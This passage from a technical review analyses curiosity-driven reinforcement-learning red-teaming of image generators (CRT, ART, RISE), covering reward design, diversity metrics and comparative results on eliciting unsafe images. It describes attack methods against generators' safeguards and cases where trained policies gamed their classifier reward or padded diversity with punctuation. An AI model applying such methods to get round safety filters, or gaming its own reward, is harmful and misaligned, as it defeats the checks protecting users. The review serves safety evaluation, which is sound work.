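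Zhao and colleagues view the n-gram bonus more favourably. They consider it adaptive because it picks the best reference for each n-gram, whereas they say average cosine similarity stagnates as the pool grows. Picking the best reference is an advantage while the pool is small, because a single near-copy can lower a prompt's bonus however many unrelated prompts are stored. With tens of thousands of stored prompts, though, it causes the saturation.

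### Adding novelty to the classifier score

Both teams add their bonuses to the classifier score, so enough novelty can make up for a weaker failure. With only the meaning bonus, at a weight of 1, a prompt that scores 0.5 and has an average similarity of 0.13 to the pool gets a reward of $0.5-0.13=0.37$. A prompt that scores 0.9 and has an average similarity of 0.6 gets only $0.9-0.6=0.3$. If both prompts are equally likely under the reference model, the optimum under CRT's KL penalty and entropy bonus makes the weaker failure $e^{0.07/0.011}$, or about 580, times as likely as the stronger one.

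The two scores differ by 0.4 and the two similarities by 0.47, so the stronger failure is preferred at any weight below $0.4/0.47$, or about 0.85. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights need tuning to stop novelty from dominating, and that the right values can depend on the model or task.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.96 is hardly important, since the classifier is imperfect and a person might find the lower-scoring output worse. They think a tester should look for varied prompts that pass a threshold. An additive bonus, however, has no threshold, so a given gain in novelty offsets the same loss in score at every score level. At a weight of 1, a nearly harmless prompt with a score of 0.05 and a similarity of 0 earns a higher reward than a copy of a successful prompt with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9.

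Zhao and colleagues therefore move the classifier score out of the reward and into a constraint. The policy maximises its diversity bonuses, with the usual KL penalty, and is penalised if the target's outputs score below a threshold for unsafety. The weight on the constraint penalty rises while the policy misses the threshold and falls once it meets it. The constraint applies to the average score, so the policy can still write some harmless prompts as long as others score well above the threshold.

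Another option is to divide the reward instead of adding to it. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, calculate how crowded the region around each output is within the current group of samples:

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i},\qquad \rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the embedding of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and $h$ sets how close two outputs must be to count as neighbours. If three nearly identical pictures score 0.9 and a very different one scores 0.5, the rewards are about 0.3 for each of the three and 0.5 for the fourth. A weaker failure can therefore earn a larger reward than a stronger one, but a picture that scores 0 gets 0, however unusual it is.

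This measure responds to gaps because distant outputs contribute almost nothing to $\rho$. Shekhawat and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with four equally rewarding regions. Ordinary GRPO sent every path to one region, while the scaled version sent 24% to 26% of paths to each. With scaling, the average unscaled reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, partly because ordinary GRPO had concentrated its paths near the top of one peak. The method reduces crowding within a group, but it has no reference pool, so it can't detect when the policy repeats outputs from earlier groups.

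### A reward that changes during training

A prompt's novelty bonus changes during training, while its classifier score stays the same apart from random variation between images. At any given moment, the optimal policy is as concentrated as it would be without the bonus, because a small lead in total reward still makes one prompt far more likely than another. Most of the added variety comes from changes over time in which kind of prompt has the highest total reward.

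The five teapot situations show how well this could work. Suppose two prompts about the same situation have a similarity of 0.9, and two about different situations have a similarity of 0.2. If a situation makes up a fraction $f$ of the pool, its average similarity to the pool is

$$0.9f+0.2(1-f)=0.2+0.7f.$$

The generator writes more prompts for whichever situation has the highest total reward, which raises that situation's $f$ and lowers its bonus. The shares stop changing when all five totals are equal. With the meaning bonus at weight 1 and the scores given earlier (0.95, 0.94, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85), mirrors make up about 26% of the pool and broken china about 12%. With only the KL penalty and entropy bonus, broken china would make up less than one prompt in 10,000.

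That hopeful case assumes that the embedding separates the five situations cleanly and that the policy can keep switching between them. It also describes the pool over the whole run, whereas the policy might write almost entirely about mirrors for a while and then almost entirely about steam. Hong and colleagues evaluate every prompt written during training, so covering the situations one after another is enough for their evaluation. Wang and colleagues test the finished policy, which writes ten prompts for each of 500 seed examples. If it has stopped writing about mirrors by then, the test will miss the mirror failures.

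This may explain why the two teams chose different pools. Hong and colleagues keep the full history, which reaches 100,000 prompts in their text-continuation runs and 40,000 in their main instruction-following runs. Wang and colleagues keep only the latest 1,000, to help prevent the policy from forgetting approaches that worked earlier in training. A kind of prompt that was common early on can be penalized for the rest of the run under a full history, but under the shorter pool the penalty ends once the policy has written 1,000 prompts of other kinds.

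A long history also makes the bonus slow to react. When the policy adds a prompt $z$ to a pool of $m$ prompts, the centre moves by

$$\frac{u(z)-c}{m+1},$$

which becomes tiny as $m$ grows. Suppose the policy finds an unusual prompt with an average similarity of 0.13 and writes it 128 times in a row, a full round of training in CRT. In a pool of 40,000, its average similarity rises only to 0.133. In a pool of the latest 1,000, it rises to about 0.24. To reach 0.6, the policy would have to repeat the prompt about 47,000 times with the full history, which is more than the whole run, but only about 540 times with the shorter pool.

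Zhao and colleagues found that CRT's bonus let the policy repeat outliers, because new prompts had less and less effect on the average. Their nearest-neighbour bonus prevents this without discarding anything from the pool. Once the pool contains $k$ copies of a prompt, all of that prompt's nearest neighbours are identical to it, so its similarity is 1 however large the pool is.

With a short pool, however, a policy could cycle through a few familiar subjects, staying on each long enough for the others to drop out of the pool, and collect a high bonus each time it returned to one. Wang and colleagues give a plausible reason for choosing a short pool, but their ablation study removes reward terms without varying the pool size, so it can't show whether forgetting or cycling is the bigger problem.

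### What a group comparison removes

The training algorithm also affects how much of the bonus reaches the policy. Under GRPO, only differences within a group count. If every prompt in the group receives the same bonus $b$, the average rises by $b$, the standard deviation stays the same, and the advantages do not change:

$$\frac{(R_i+b)-(\bar R+b)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

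A multiplier that is the same for every output also cancels out. Shekhawat and colleagues note that their scaling has no effect if $h$ is so large that every output appears equally crowded.

Wang and colleagues generate eight prompts per group. If all eight are copies of an overused prompt, they receive the same low text bonuses, which cancel out. The bonuses then do nothing to move the policy away from the copies, even though this is when they would be most useful.

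One different prompt is enough to change this. Suppose all eight prompts score 0.9, but seven have an average similarity of 0.80 and one has 0.70. Counting only the meaning bonus, the different prompt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. Without the bonus, every advantage would be zero. The advantages would be the same with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, because GRPO rewards a prompt for being more novel than the others in its group and adds nothing when the group as a whole is novel.

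With PPO, if the bonus falls for every prompt the policy currently generates, the rewards are lower than the value function predicted, and all of those prompts become less likely. This continues until the value function learns to predict the lower rewards, so PPO can respond temporarily to a change that GRPO would cancel.

### Why the best prompt can change

One kind of reward shaping adds extra rewards without changing which behaviour is best. It is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds

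$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards are discounted. When these extra rewards are added up over an episode with the same discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the program started. In a maze, potentials could reward the program for each step towards the exit, but every route from the same starting point would gain or lose the same amount in total. A detour would therefore earn nothing extra, and the best route would stay the same.

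In prompt writing, the starting state is the input $z$ and the episode ends when the prompt is finished, so the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(z)$ whatever the policy writes. Potentials could still give earlier feedback on half-written prompts, which might help the policy learn which words mattered. But they can't favor one finished prompt over another, and if the shaping term goes into the total reward for each prompt, GRPO cancels it because every prompt in the group gets the same amount.

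A novelty bonus depends on the finished prompt or its picture. Adding it changes the difference between two prompts' total rewards by $B(x_1)-B(x_2)$, and if this outweighs the difference in their classifier scores, the best prompt changes. Rewriting the bonus as a potential does not prevent this, because the potential would have to equal $B(x)$ when the prompt is finished, and potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best prompt only if the potential is 0 at that point.

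Count-based bonuses can also change which action is best, but they shrink as visits add up, and the game's own reward then determines the best action. The average-similarity bonus has no built-in decline. A permanent change in which action is best would be a fault in a game-playing program, because the aim is still to win. But a red-team policy needs some change in what counts as best, because collapse would remain optimal under a bonus guaranteed not to change the best policy.

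## Head-to-head experiments on image generators

Hong et al. and Wang et al. each trained policies with and without novelty bonuses against the same image generators. In both comparisons, the bonuses made the prompts much more varied. Only Wang et al. also measured the variety of the pictures, which increased far less.

### The original CRT experiment

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 against Stable Diffusion 2.1, taking the reward from Falconsai's public classifier, which estimates whether a picture is "not safe for work". Each method generated 10,000 prompts, far fewer than in their main text experiments, so the SelfBLEU bonus had less time to saturate.

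Plain RL was the only baseline in the image experiments. In the text experiments, Hong and colleagues also trained a policy with a bonus for eliciting varied chatbot replies, but they left it out here because the target produced images. An image embedding could have replaced the sentence embedding in that bonus, and Wang and colleagues used one this way a year later.

The two policies produced similar shares of unsafe pictures across the classifier thresholds, but CRT's prompts were clearly more varied in both wording and meaning. Hong and colleagues conclude that their approach also works for image generators, but their evidence shows only that it makes the prompts more varied, because they did not measure how much the pictures differed. They also present the results only as graphs, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with later work.

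Hong and colleagues also report fewer checks for the image experiments than for their text experiments. They used three random seeds for the text experiments but do not say how many runs the image results come from. For one chatbot, they compared the classifier's results with those of other classifiers, but they describe no such comparison for images. They also do not say whether they trained the image policy with the gibberish penalty, which matters because nonsense can make a set of prompts look more varied.

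### Plain RL and CRT in three harm categories

Wang and colleagues compared plain RL and CRT on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a newer model that is harder to prompt into producing unsafe content. They trained separate policies for nudity, violence and hate. Each input contained one seed example, which was a description of harmful content that another language model had written. Hong and colleagues had started from harmless prompts, so their policy had to search further.

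After training, each policy wrote 5,000 prompts per category, and the generator produced one image for each prompt. The classifier score is the average output of three image classifiers for nudity and of two for violence and hate. Lexical diversity is 1 minus the average SelfBLEU score. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the prompts' embeddings, and image diversity is the same calculation for the images. A set of identical items would score 0 on all three diversity measures. In each cell below, the first number is for plain RL and the second is for CRT.

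| Generator | Category | Mean classifier score | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Nudity | 0.842 → 0.757 | 0.073 → 0.863 | 0.095 → 0.474 | 0.338 → 0.418 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Violence | 0.986 → 0.880 | 0.040 → 0.786 | 0.037 → 0.353 | 0.327 → 0.457 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Hate | 0.145 → 0.583 | 0.008 → 0.866 | 0.031 → 0.386 | 0.658 → 0.501 |
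| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Nudity | 0.933 → 0.853 | 0.047 → 0.751 | 0.025 → 0.760 | 0.180 → 0.302 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Violence | 0.997 → 0.922 | 0.030 → 0.848 | 0.020 → 0.412 | 0.250 → 0.350 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Hate | 0.988 → 0.887 | 0.009 → 0.867 | 0.010 → 0.531 | 0.246 → 0.346 |

Plain RL collapsed in all six settings, producing almost the same prompt whatever its input. Its lexical diversity never exceeded 0.073, even though the prompts came from 500 different seed examples. CRT's lexical diversity was at least 0.751 in every setting, and its semantic diversity was also much higher than plain RL's.

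The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the bonuses. Wang and colleagues built their own method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. They mention that CRT uses GPT-2, but they don't say which model their plain RL and CRT baselines started from. They describe CRT as plain RL with added rewards for lexical and semantic variety, which suggests that the two baselines shared everything else, but they don't list the baselines' settings. They also report only one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so a difference of 0.08 in image diversity in any one setting could be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 0.8 in lexical diversity that recurs in six settings.

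### The cost in classifier score

In five of the six settings, CRT's mean score was 0.075 to 0.106 lower than plain RL's. Hong and colleagues had found the two methods comparably effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the difference may come from how the two teams tested. Hong and colleagues' figures include the early prompts that plain RL wrote before it found any that worked. Wang and colleagues tested only the finished policies, and by then plain RL has settled on its best prompt and loses no score by varying its prompts.

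For nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mean score fell from 0.842 with plain RL to 0.757 with CRT. This could happen if a tenth of CRT's prompts failed completely and the rest did as well as those of plain RL, in which case a tester could make up for the failures by generating about 11% more pictures. It could also happen if every picture scored 0.085 lower, which might not matter to a tester if the pictures were still clearly unsafe.

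CRT's mean scores imply a minimum success rate. Suppose a picture counts as unsafe when it scores above 0.5. If a fraction $p$ of the pictures pass that mark, they can score at most 1 each and the others at most 0.5 each, so the mean can't exceed $p+0.5(1-p)$. A mean of 0.757 therefore requires $p$ to be at least 0.514. Across the five settings, the same calculation gives minimum success rates of 51% to 84%. Even at the lowest of these rates, CRT's policies produced thousands of differently worded prompts that the classifiers counted as successes.

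### A case where plain RL failed

The exception is hate on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where plain RL reached a mean score of only 0.145, compared with 0.583 for CRT. With a mean that low, at most 29% of plain RL's pictures can have scored above 0.5. Its policy had collapsed more completely here than anywhere else, with a lexical diversity of 0.008, but the resulting prompt seldom worked.

Wang and colleagues observe that plain RL tends to converge quickly on a few poor solutions. Training reinforces early successes even when they are weak, so the policy mostly repeats them and rarely tries prompts that would have scored higher.

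A novelty bonus works against this collapse. The collapsed policy's prompts had an average semantic similarity of 0.969, compared with 0.614 for CRT's prompts in the same setting. At the weight Hong and colleagues used, reducing similarity by that much would add 0.355 to the reward, more than twice what the collapsed policy earned from the classifiers. The bonus would therefore have rewarded the policy for moving away from its poor solution even before it found a better one.

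CRT's success in this one setting offsets its lower scores elsewhere, so the averages over all six settings are nearly equal, at 0.815 for plain RL and 0.814 for CRT. It is unclear how often CRT would succeed where plain RL fails. Plain RL scored 0.988 in the hate category on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so the category is not always too hard for it, and its failure on the older model may have been bad luck in one run.

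### Why the pictures varied less than the prompts

The bonuses increased image diversity far less than lexical diversity. Excluding the setting where plain RL failed, image diversity rose by 0.080 to 0.130, while lexical diversity rose by at least 0.70. Wang and colleagues describe the CRT baseline as having only the two text bonuses, so it was not rewarded for producing different images, and any gain in image diversity was a by-product.

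Some variety in the pictures comes from the generator, which starts each picture from random noise. In those five settings, plain RL wrote nearly identical prompts, yet its pictures still had a diversity of 0.180 to 0.338. The amount of variety the generator adds depends on the prompt. In the failed run, prompts that were almost word-for-word copies of each other produced pictures with a diversity of 0.658, higher than CRT reached in any setting, evidently because the prompt left most of the picture unspecified. Most of those pictures were harmless.

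In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran ART, which uses two language models to search for innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. Its images were mostly harmless, with mean scores between 0.040 and 0.176, but their diversity, between 0.707 and 0.740, gives an idea of the upper end of the scale. CRT's prompts were more varied in wording than ART's in all six settings, yet its image diversity was only about a fifth to a third of the way from plain RL's to ART's. Testers can't expect to close the whole gap, because unsafe images from one category are bound to have something in common.

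The widest mismatch between prompt and image diversity is in the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where CRT's semantic diversity was 0.760, the highest of its six values, and its image diversity was 0.302, the lowest. One possible explanation is that the prompts shared a short element that determined the picture, while the rest of the text varied and had little effect. Such prompts would still score well on both text bonuses, which measure the whole prompt rather than just the part that determines the picture.

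CRT's gain in image diversity may also come partly from failures. The figures in the table cover all 5,000 pictures in each setting, whatever they scored. Return to the case in which a tenth of CRT's nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed. Suppose that the successful pictures were no more varied than those of plain RL, with an average similarity of 0.662, and that the failures were as unlike everything else as ART's pictures, with an average similarity of 0.261. A pair of pictures contains no failure 81% of the time, so the image diversity would be

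$$1-(0.81\times0.662+0.19\times0.261)\approx0.414.$$

The measured value was 0.418. On the same assumptions, failures would account for roughly two thirds to nearly all of the gain in the other four settings where plain RL succeeded. This doesn't show that CRT's unsafe pictures were as alike as those of plain RL, because its scores may have fallen for other reasons. But the averages in the table fit that explanation about as well as they fit a real increase in variety. Wang and colleagues also plot their measures at a range of classifier thresholds, and curves for the unsafe pictures alone are better evidence of variety than the averages. How well such scores reflect the range of failures found is a separate question.

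Wang and colleagues' own method includes a bonus for producing different pictures, but it also adds a reward for passing safety filters and starts from a policy already trained on examples, so its results can't be attributed to the image bonus. Its image diversity was higher than CRT's in three of the six settings and lower in the other three. For hate on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, its prompts were less varied than CRT's in wording (0.684 compared with 0.867) but slightly more varied in meaning (0.600 compared with 0.531), and its pictures were more varied (0.458 compared with 0.346). Ranking methods by the variety of their wording can therefore give the reverse of the order found by ranking them by the variety of their pictures.

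### Is CRT tied to one generator?

*ART* (2024), which introduced the ART method, criticises CRT for depending on the generator it trains against and for generalising poorly. Its feature-by-feature comparison of the two methods credits CRT for diversity and for writing prompts that look safe, but not for working with any generator, adapting to other categories of harm, or producing test prompts continuously.

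Part of this criticism is wrong. Contrary to the paper's claim, CRT doesn't need gradients from the image generator, even indirectly. RL training uses gradients of the policy's own probabilities and needs only pictures to score from the generator. The paper is also wrong that CRT can't move beyond one kind of unsafe content. Wang and colleagues trained it on violence and hate by changing the classifiers and the seed examples. A trained policy can also write as many prompts as a tester wants, although a collapsed one will keep writing the same few.

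The rest of the criticism is fair, because the policy learns which prompts work on one generator, and a developer with a new generator has to train again or hope that the old prompts still work. Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each generator and category. The RL stage of their own method took about 60 hours on average on a single high-end graphics processor, so covering six settings would take about 360 hours.

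*ART* avoids this by training its language models in advance. One model looks at a picture and suggests changes, and the other rewrites the prompt. They learn from about 15,600 prompts that looked safe but had produced unsafe pictures, and can then work on any generator without further training. The paper reports success rates of 56% to 63% on three open models, which are hard to reconcile with the mean scores of 0.040 to 0.176 that Wang and colleagues measured for the same method. The two teams used different classifiers and measured success differently, and Wang and colleagues started ART from its fixed default prompt about a cat. ART's task is also harder than CRT's, since it looks for unsafe pictures that ordinary users might get by accident.

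### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 2024. In a more recent comparison, *RISE* (2026), Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues at the company White Circle used CRT to train a policy against FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs. The policy was a baseline for their own method, in which a language model repeatedly revises written strategies for composing prompts.

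Kharlapenko and colleagues first used a Falconsai classifier to reward the policy, as Hong and colleagues had done. The policy's success rate was 100% according to that classifier. Kharlapenko and colleagues then rescored the same results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that they had given strict written criteria and checked against human labels, and the success rate fell to 0%. The policy had learned to score well on the classifier without producing what the testers were looking for.

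This result weakens the evidence from the original CRT experiment, in which a classifier from the same source provided both the reward and the measure of success. It does not show that the original policy found nothing, because Kharlapenko and colleagues put a moderation service around their generator, which removes some pictures that would have counted, and used stricter criteria for nudity than a general "not safe for work" label. Wang and colleagues average the scores of two or three classifiers, so their results depend less on the quirks of any one classifier, but they also used that average as the reward.

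Training the policy on the Gemini score instead raised its success rate to 13.0%. Even that figure is probably too high, because on four other generators people confirmed only 51% to 68% of the nudity violations that Gemini flagged. If the same held for FLUX.2, 7% to 9% of the pictures would be real violations.

The 13.0% success rate also depended on the moderation service's permissive setting. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the same policy and generator under a stricter setting, the success rate fell to 0%. This supports and extends the criticism in *ART*, since the policy failed even on a stricter version of the system it had trained on.

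Training under the strict setting from the start also gave 0%. Curiosity should help most here, because success is rare and the policy has to search widely, but if nearly every prompt scores zero, the novelty bonus is almost the only thing that separates one prompt from another. That bonus rewards any departure from earlier prompts, whether or not it leads towards a failure. The policy trained on only several thousand images, fewer than in the original experiment, and a longer run might have found a failure. Kharlapenko and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a plain RL policy alongside the CRT one, so it shows the limits of the whole method on a guarded system but not how much the bonuses contribute.

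They also tested prompts from DREAM, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that models a distribution over prompts instead of improving prompts one at a time. They sent commercial generators 2,048 of the prompts that Li and colleagues had released, without repeating the training. Gemini judged 0.8% of the results from DALL·E 3 to be violations, and none of those from the newer GPT-Image-2. The prompts had been produced against an older open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the test shows how poorly stored prompts work on newer generators. It provides little evidence of what the method would find if someone trained it on a current one.

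In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-schnell and other text-to-image models. They compared their method with ART, the FLIRT method of Mehrabi and colleagues, and Groot, which rewrites prompts according to a fixed scheme. They did not compare it with a policy trained with CRT.

Their own method keeps a running score for each token, based on the pictures that followed when the token appeared in a prompt, and makes high-scoring tokens more likely in later prompts, without training any weights. A repetition penalty divides this boost by $1+0.5n$, where $n$ grows as the token is reused, so after ten uses a sixth of the boost remains. This penalty is close to the count-based novelty bonuses from games, applied to words. Removing both the boost and the penalty lowered the success rate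 from 37.67% to 24.50% in one category on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but this test doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

The paper also shows how much the success rate depends on the judge. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ART succeeded 45% of the time according to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and 34% according to LlavaGuard, one of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues used. The rate was 1.6% according to Google's commercial SafeSearch service, which covers fewer kinds of content. On FLUX.1-schnell, ART's rate was 44% according to Gemma 3. When three people reviewed a sample of the results, a majority agreed on a success in 5.5% of cases. These two rates are not quite comparable, because the automatic count used three pictures per prompt and required only one to be unsafe. Even so, the choice of judge changed the results by far more than the 0.075 to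 0.106 that separated CRT from plain RL in most of Wang and colleagues' settings.

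## Whether diversity scores measure coverage of failures

Hong and colleagues evaluate CRT with nearly the same formulas that they use as rewards. Semantic diversity, for example, is

$$D=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(x_i)\cdot u(x_j),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the prompts in the sample and $u(x)$ is a prompt's embedding scaled to length 1. This is the form that Wang and colleagues print. The double average equals the squared length of the sample's average vector, so the score, like the bonus, depends only on the centre of the sample.

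The reward compares a prompt with everything the policy has already written, while the score compares it with the rest of a finished sample. Even so, a policy trained to avoid resembling its earlier prompts will nearly always produce a varied sample. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the policy found more kinds of failure. CRT would likely beat plain RL on these scores even if both policies exposed the same faults. Training can also raise the scores in unwanted ways. Wang and colleagues noticed that, after long training, their policy began to increase diversity by misusing punctuation, and they added a rule against it.

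Image diversity is a fairer test of CRT than text diversity because CRT isn't rewarded for it. CRT's gain in image diversity was much smaller than its gain in the text scores. For Wang and colleagues' own method, image diversity is also circular, since the reward and the score use the same DreamSim embeddings. In one chatbot experiment, Hong and colleagues measured the diversity of the replies, which CRT wasn't rewarded for either. CRT drew more varied replies than the baselines, which is better evidence for the method than its prompt scores.

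### What the text scores respond to

Even without the circularity, a text score is useful only if it responds to differences in content. Tevet and Berant (2020) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowdworkers to write five different responses to the same text, then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. They collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and checked how often each measure classified a set correctly with the best possible cut-off. Guessing would be right half the time.

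| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

SelfBLEU has the same basic limitation as the n-gram measure in this test, because it also matches sequences of words. Tevet and Berant also built a harder collection, selecting the sets so that n-gram variety did not predict variety of content. The embedding measures did substantially worse on this collection. A policy trained with a SelfBLEU bonus creates a similar difficulty, because it has learned to vary its wording whether or not its prompts test anything new.

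Nonsense causes a different problem for diversity scores. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared 12 diversity measures on sets of four sentences, each of which had to include a few given words. They made some sets less varied by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and made others nonsensical by shuffling the words or asking a language model for nonsensical sentences. The table gives average diversity scores for sentences from GPT-4-turbo, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

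| Type of set | SelfBLEU diversity (three-word sequences) | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other sentence | 0.633 | 0.175 |
| Ordinary sentences with their words shuffled | 0.968 | 0.276 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 0.810 | 0.420 |

Both measures correctly scored the paraphrased sets lower. But shuffling the words raised SelfBLEU diversity almost to its maximum, and grammatical nonsense had by far the highest embedding diversity. A novelty bonus that pushes a policy towards nonsense can therefore raise both scores.

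Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which of two sets was more diverse. On sensible sets, SelfBLEU agreed with GPT-4o in 67% to 74% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the sentences. On the spoiled sets, SelfBLEU's agreement fell to between 28% and 40%, worse than chance, while average cosine similarity agreed in 70% to 87% of comparisons. SelfBLEU's poor result is partly explained by the instructions, which told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, and people checked GPT-4o's judgements only on sensible sets. The instruction also suits red teaming, however, because testers gain little from varied nonsense. SelfBLEU did about as well as the embedding measures on one of two further datasets, so its weakness depends on the kind of text.

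### Varied prompts with the same explicit words

Wang and colleagues found that CRT's prompts varied in wording, but nearly all relied on explicit words. They compiled a list of such words and measured the share of prompts that produced an unsafe picture, triggered no safety filter and contained no word from the list. For CRT, that share was 0% in all six settings.

In five settings, that zero is weak evidence by itself, because at most 25.2% of CRT's prompts produced an unsafe picture without triggering a filter. The sixth setting, hate on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, is more informative. There, 86.7% of the prompts did so, and all of these contained a listed word, so at least 86.7% of all CRT's prompts in that setting contained one. The list is broad, so a match doesn't prove that the word caused the unsafe picture.

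SelfBLEU can easily miss this kind of repetition. Hong and colleagues count sequences of two to five words, so a shared word counts only if a neighbouring word also matches. For example, "mirror beside copper teapot" and "teapot reflected under cracked mirror" share two words but no two-word sequence, so their overlap under SelfBLEU is zero.

The finding may not apply to the original CRT experiment on images, because Wang and colleagues' seed examples often contained explicit terms, unlike the harmless prompts that Hong and colleagues used.

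A policy that relies on explicit words covers a narrow range of failures, however much the rest of the prompt varies. It never tests for the failures that *ART* looks for, in which harmless-looking prompts produce unsafe images.

### Which prompts count

A diversity score also depends on whether it includes prompts that failed. Hong and colleagues exclude them by keeping only prompts whose outputs reach a chosen classifier score. They then draw 100 random subsets of 100 prompts each and report the average diversity across the subsets, repeating this at a range of thresholds. Using subsets of a fixed size makes comparisons between methods fairer, because two methods rarely have the same number of successes and SelfBLEU measures more overlap in a larger set.

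However, a sample of 100 can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among 1,000 successful prompts that have no phrases in common. In a sample of 100, only about nine prompts would have an exact copy, so lexical diversity would be about 0.91. In a sample of 10,000, each of the 1,000 prompts would appear about ten times, so lexical diversity would be almost zero. Semantic diversity is much less sensitive to sample size. Reducing the sample from 10,000 prompts to 100 changes it by at most about 0.01, because the calculation pairs each prompt with itself.

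Small samples also often miss rare failures. If one success in 1,000 is of a certain kind, about 90% of samples of 100 will not include it. In the other 10%, one unusual prompt among 100 hardly changes the average, although it may be the most valuable discovery in the run.

Wang and colleagues use the same sampling method, but they apply a threshold only in their curves, so their tables also count failed attempts to produce harmful images. This affects image diversity most. ART's mostly harmless images were far more varied than CRT's, and the other methods follow the same pattern. The tables contain 32 results, one per method in each setting. In 15 of them, the mean classifier score is below 0.35 and image diversity is at least 0.648. In the other 17, the mean score is above 0.5 and image diversity is at most 0.501. Without a threshold, a method can apparently get high image diversity just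 by failing to produce harmful images.

Diversity scores can also be higher for failed runs when the target is a text model. When Hong and colleagues trained plain RL against GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with four random seeds, two runs found successful prompts that varied little, while the other two found no successful prompts but appeared highly diverse.

A threshold removes this advantage, except for harmless outputs that the classifier wrongly scores as unsafe. The diversity score still doesn't show how many successes there were. A policy with 100 varied successes out of 10,000 prompts could score higher on diversity than one with 9,000 successes covering more kinds of failure. The success rate therefore has to be reported too, as both teams do, but even together the two numbers don't show how many kinds of failure a policy found.

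### Training history and finished policy

Hong and colleagues evaluate the full training history, while Wang and colleagues evaluate the finished policy, and these can give opposite results for the same run. A policy might write 2,000 prompts about teapots in mirrors, then 2,000 about steam, and so on through the five faults. If all the prompts succeed and the embeddings of different faults are at right angles, the training history has a semantic diversity of about 0.8. The finished policy writes only about the last fault, so its diversity is close to zero.

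A policy that mixed all five faults evenly throughout would score about 0.8 on both samples. Hong and colleagues' evaluation can't distinguish between these two policies, so their results don't show that CRT ends with a varied policy. Wang and colleagues' results provide some evidence that it does, since their finished CRT policies still wrote prompts with much more varied wording and meaning than plain RL policies did.

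The full history is the right sample for building a collection of test prompts, because the policy has already written them and the target has already produced an output for each. A developer who plans to run the policy again on a new version of the target needs a sample from the finished policy, which shows what it can still do. Saving copies of the policy at several stages of training would preserve skills that it later loses, but the developer would then have to test each copy.

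Some of a finished policy's variety may also come from its inputs. Wang and colleagues pool the prompts from all 500 seed examples, so a policy that only paraphrased its seeds would still produce much of their variety. Tevet and Berant avoid this by measuring diversity among responses to the same text and averaging over texts. In red teaming, one could compare the ten prompts for each seed in the same way, and also calculate the diversity of the seeds themselves as a baseline.

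### How many groups a score implies

It is hard to translate a semantic diversity score into a number of failures. In the simplest case, the prompts form $k$ equally large groups, with identical embeddings inside each group and right angles between groups. If one draws two prompts at random, they come from the same group with probability $1/k$ and have a similarity of 1. Otherwise their similarity is 0. The average similarity is therefore $1/k$, and

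$$D=1-\frac1k.$$

The score is 0.5 for two groups, 0.8 for five, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The first few groups account for most of the scale, so a policy that went from finding ten kinds of failure to finding a hundred would gain only 0.09.

For nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1, CRT's semantic diversity was 0.474, which is about what two such groups would give. This is only an illustration, because real embeddings are not so tidy. Prompts about different subjects usually have some similarity, especially if they all describe pictures. If prompts from different groups have a similarity of $s$, the formula becomes

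$$D=(1-s)\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

A score of 0.474 would imply about five groups if $s=0.4$ and about 19 if $s=0.5$. A single group whose prompts have an average similarity of 0.526 would also score 0.474. Converting the score into a count requires knowing how similar two prompts about the same failure usually are.

Groups of unequal size make the score still less informative. If group $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the prompts and different groups are again at right angles, then

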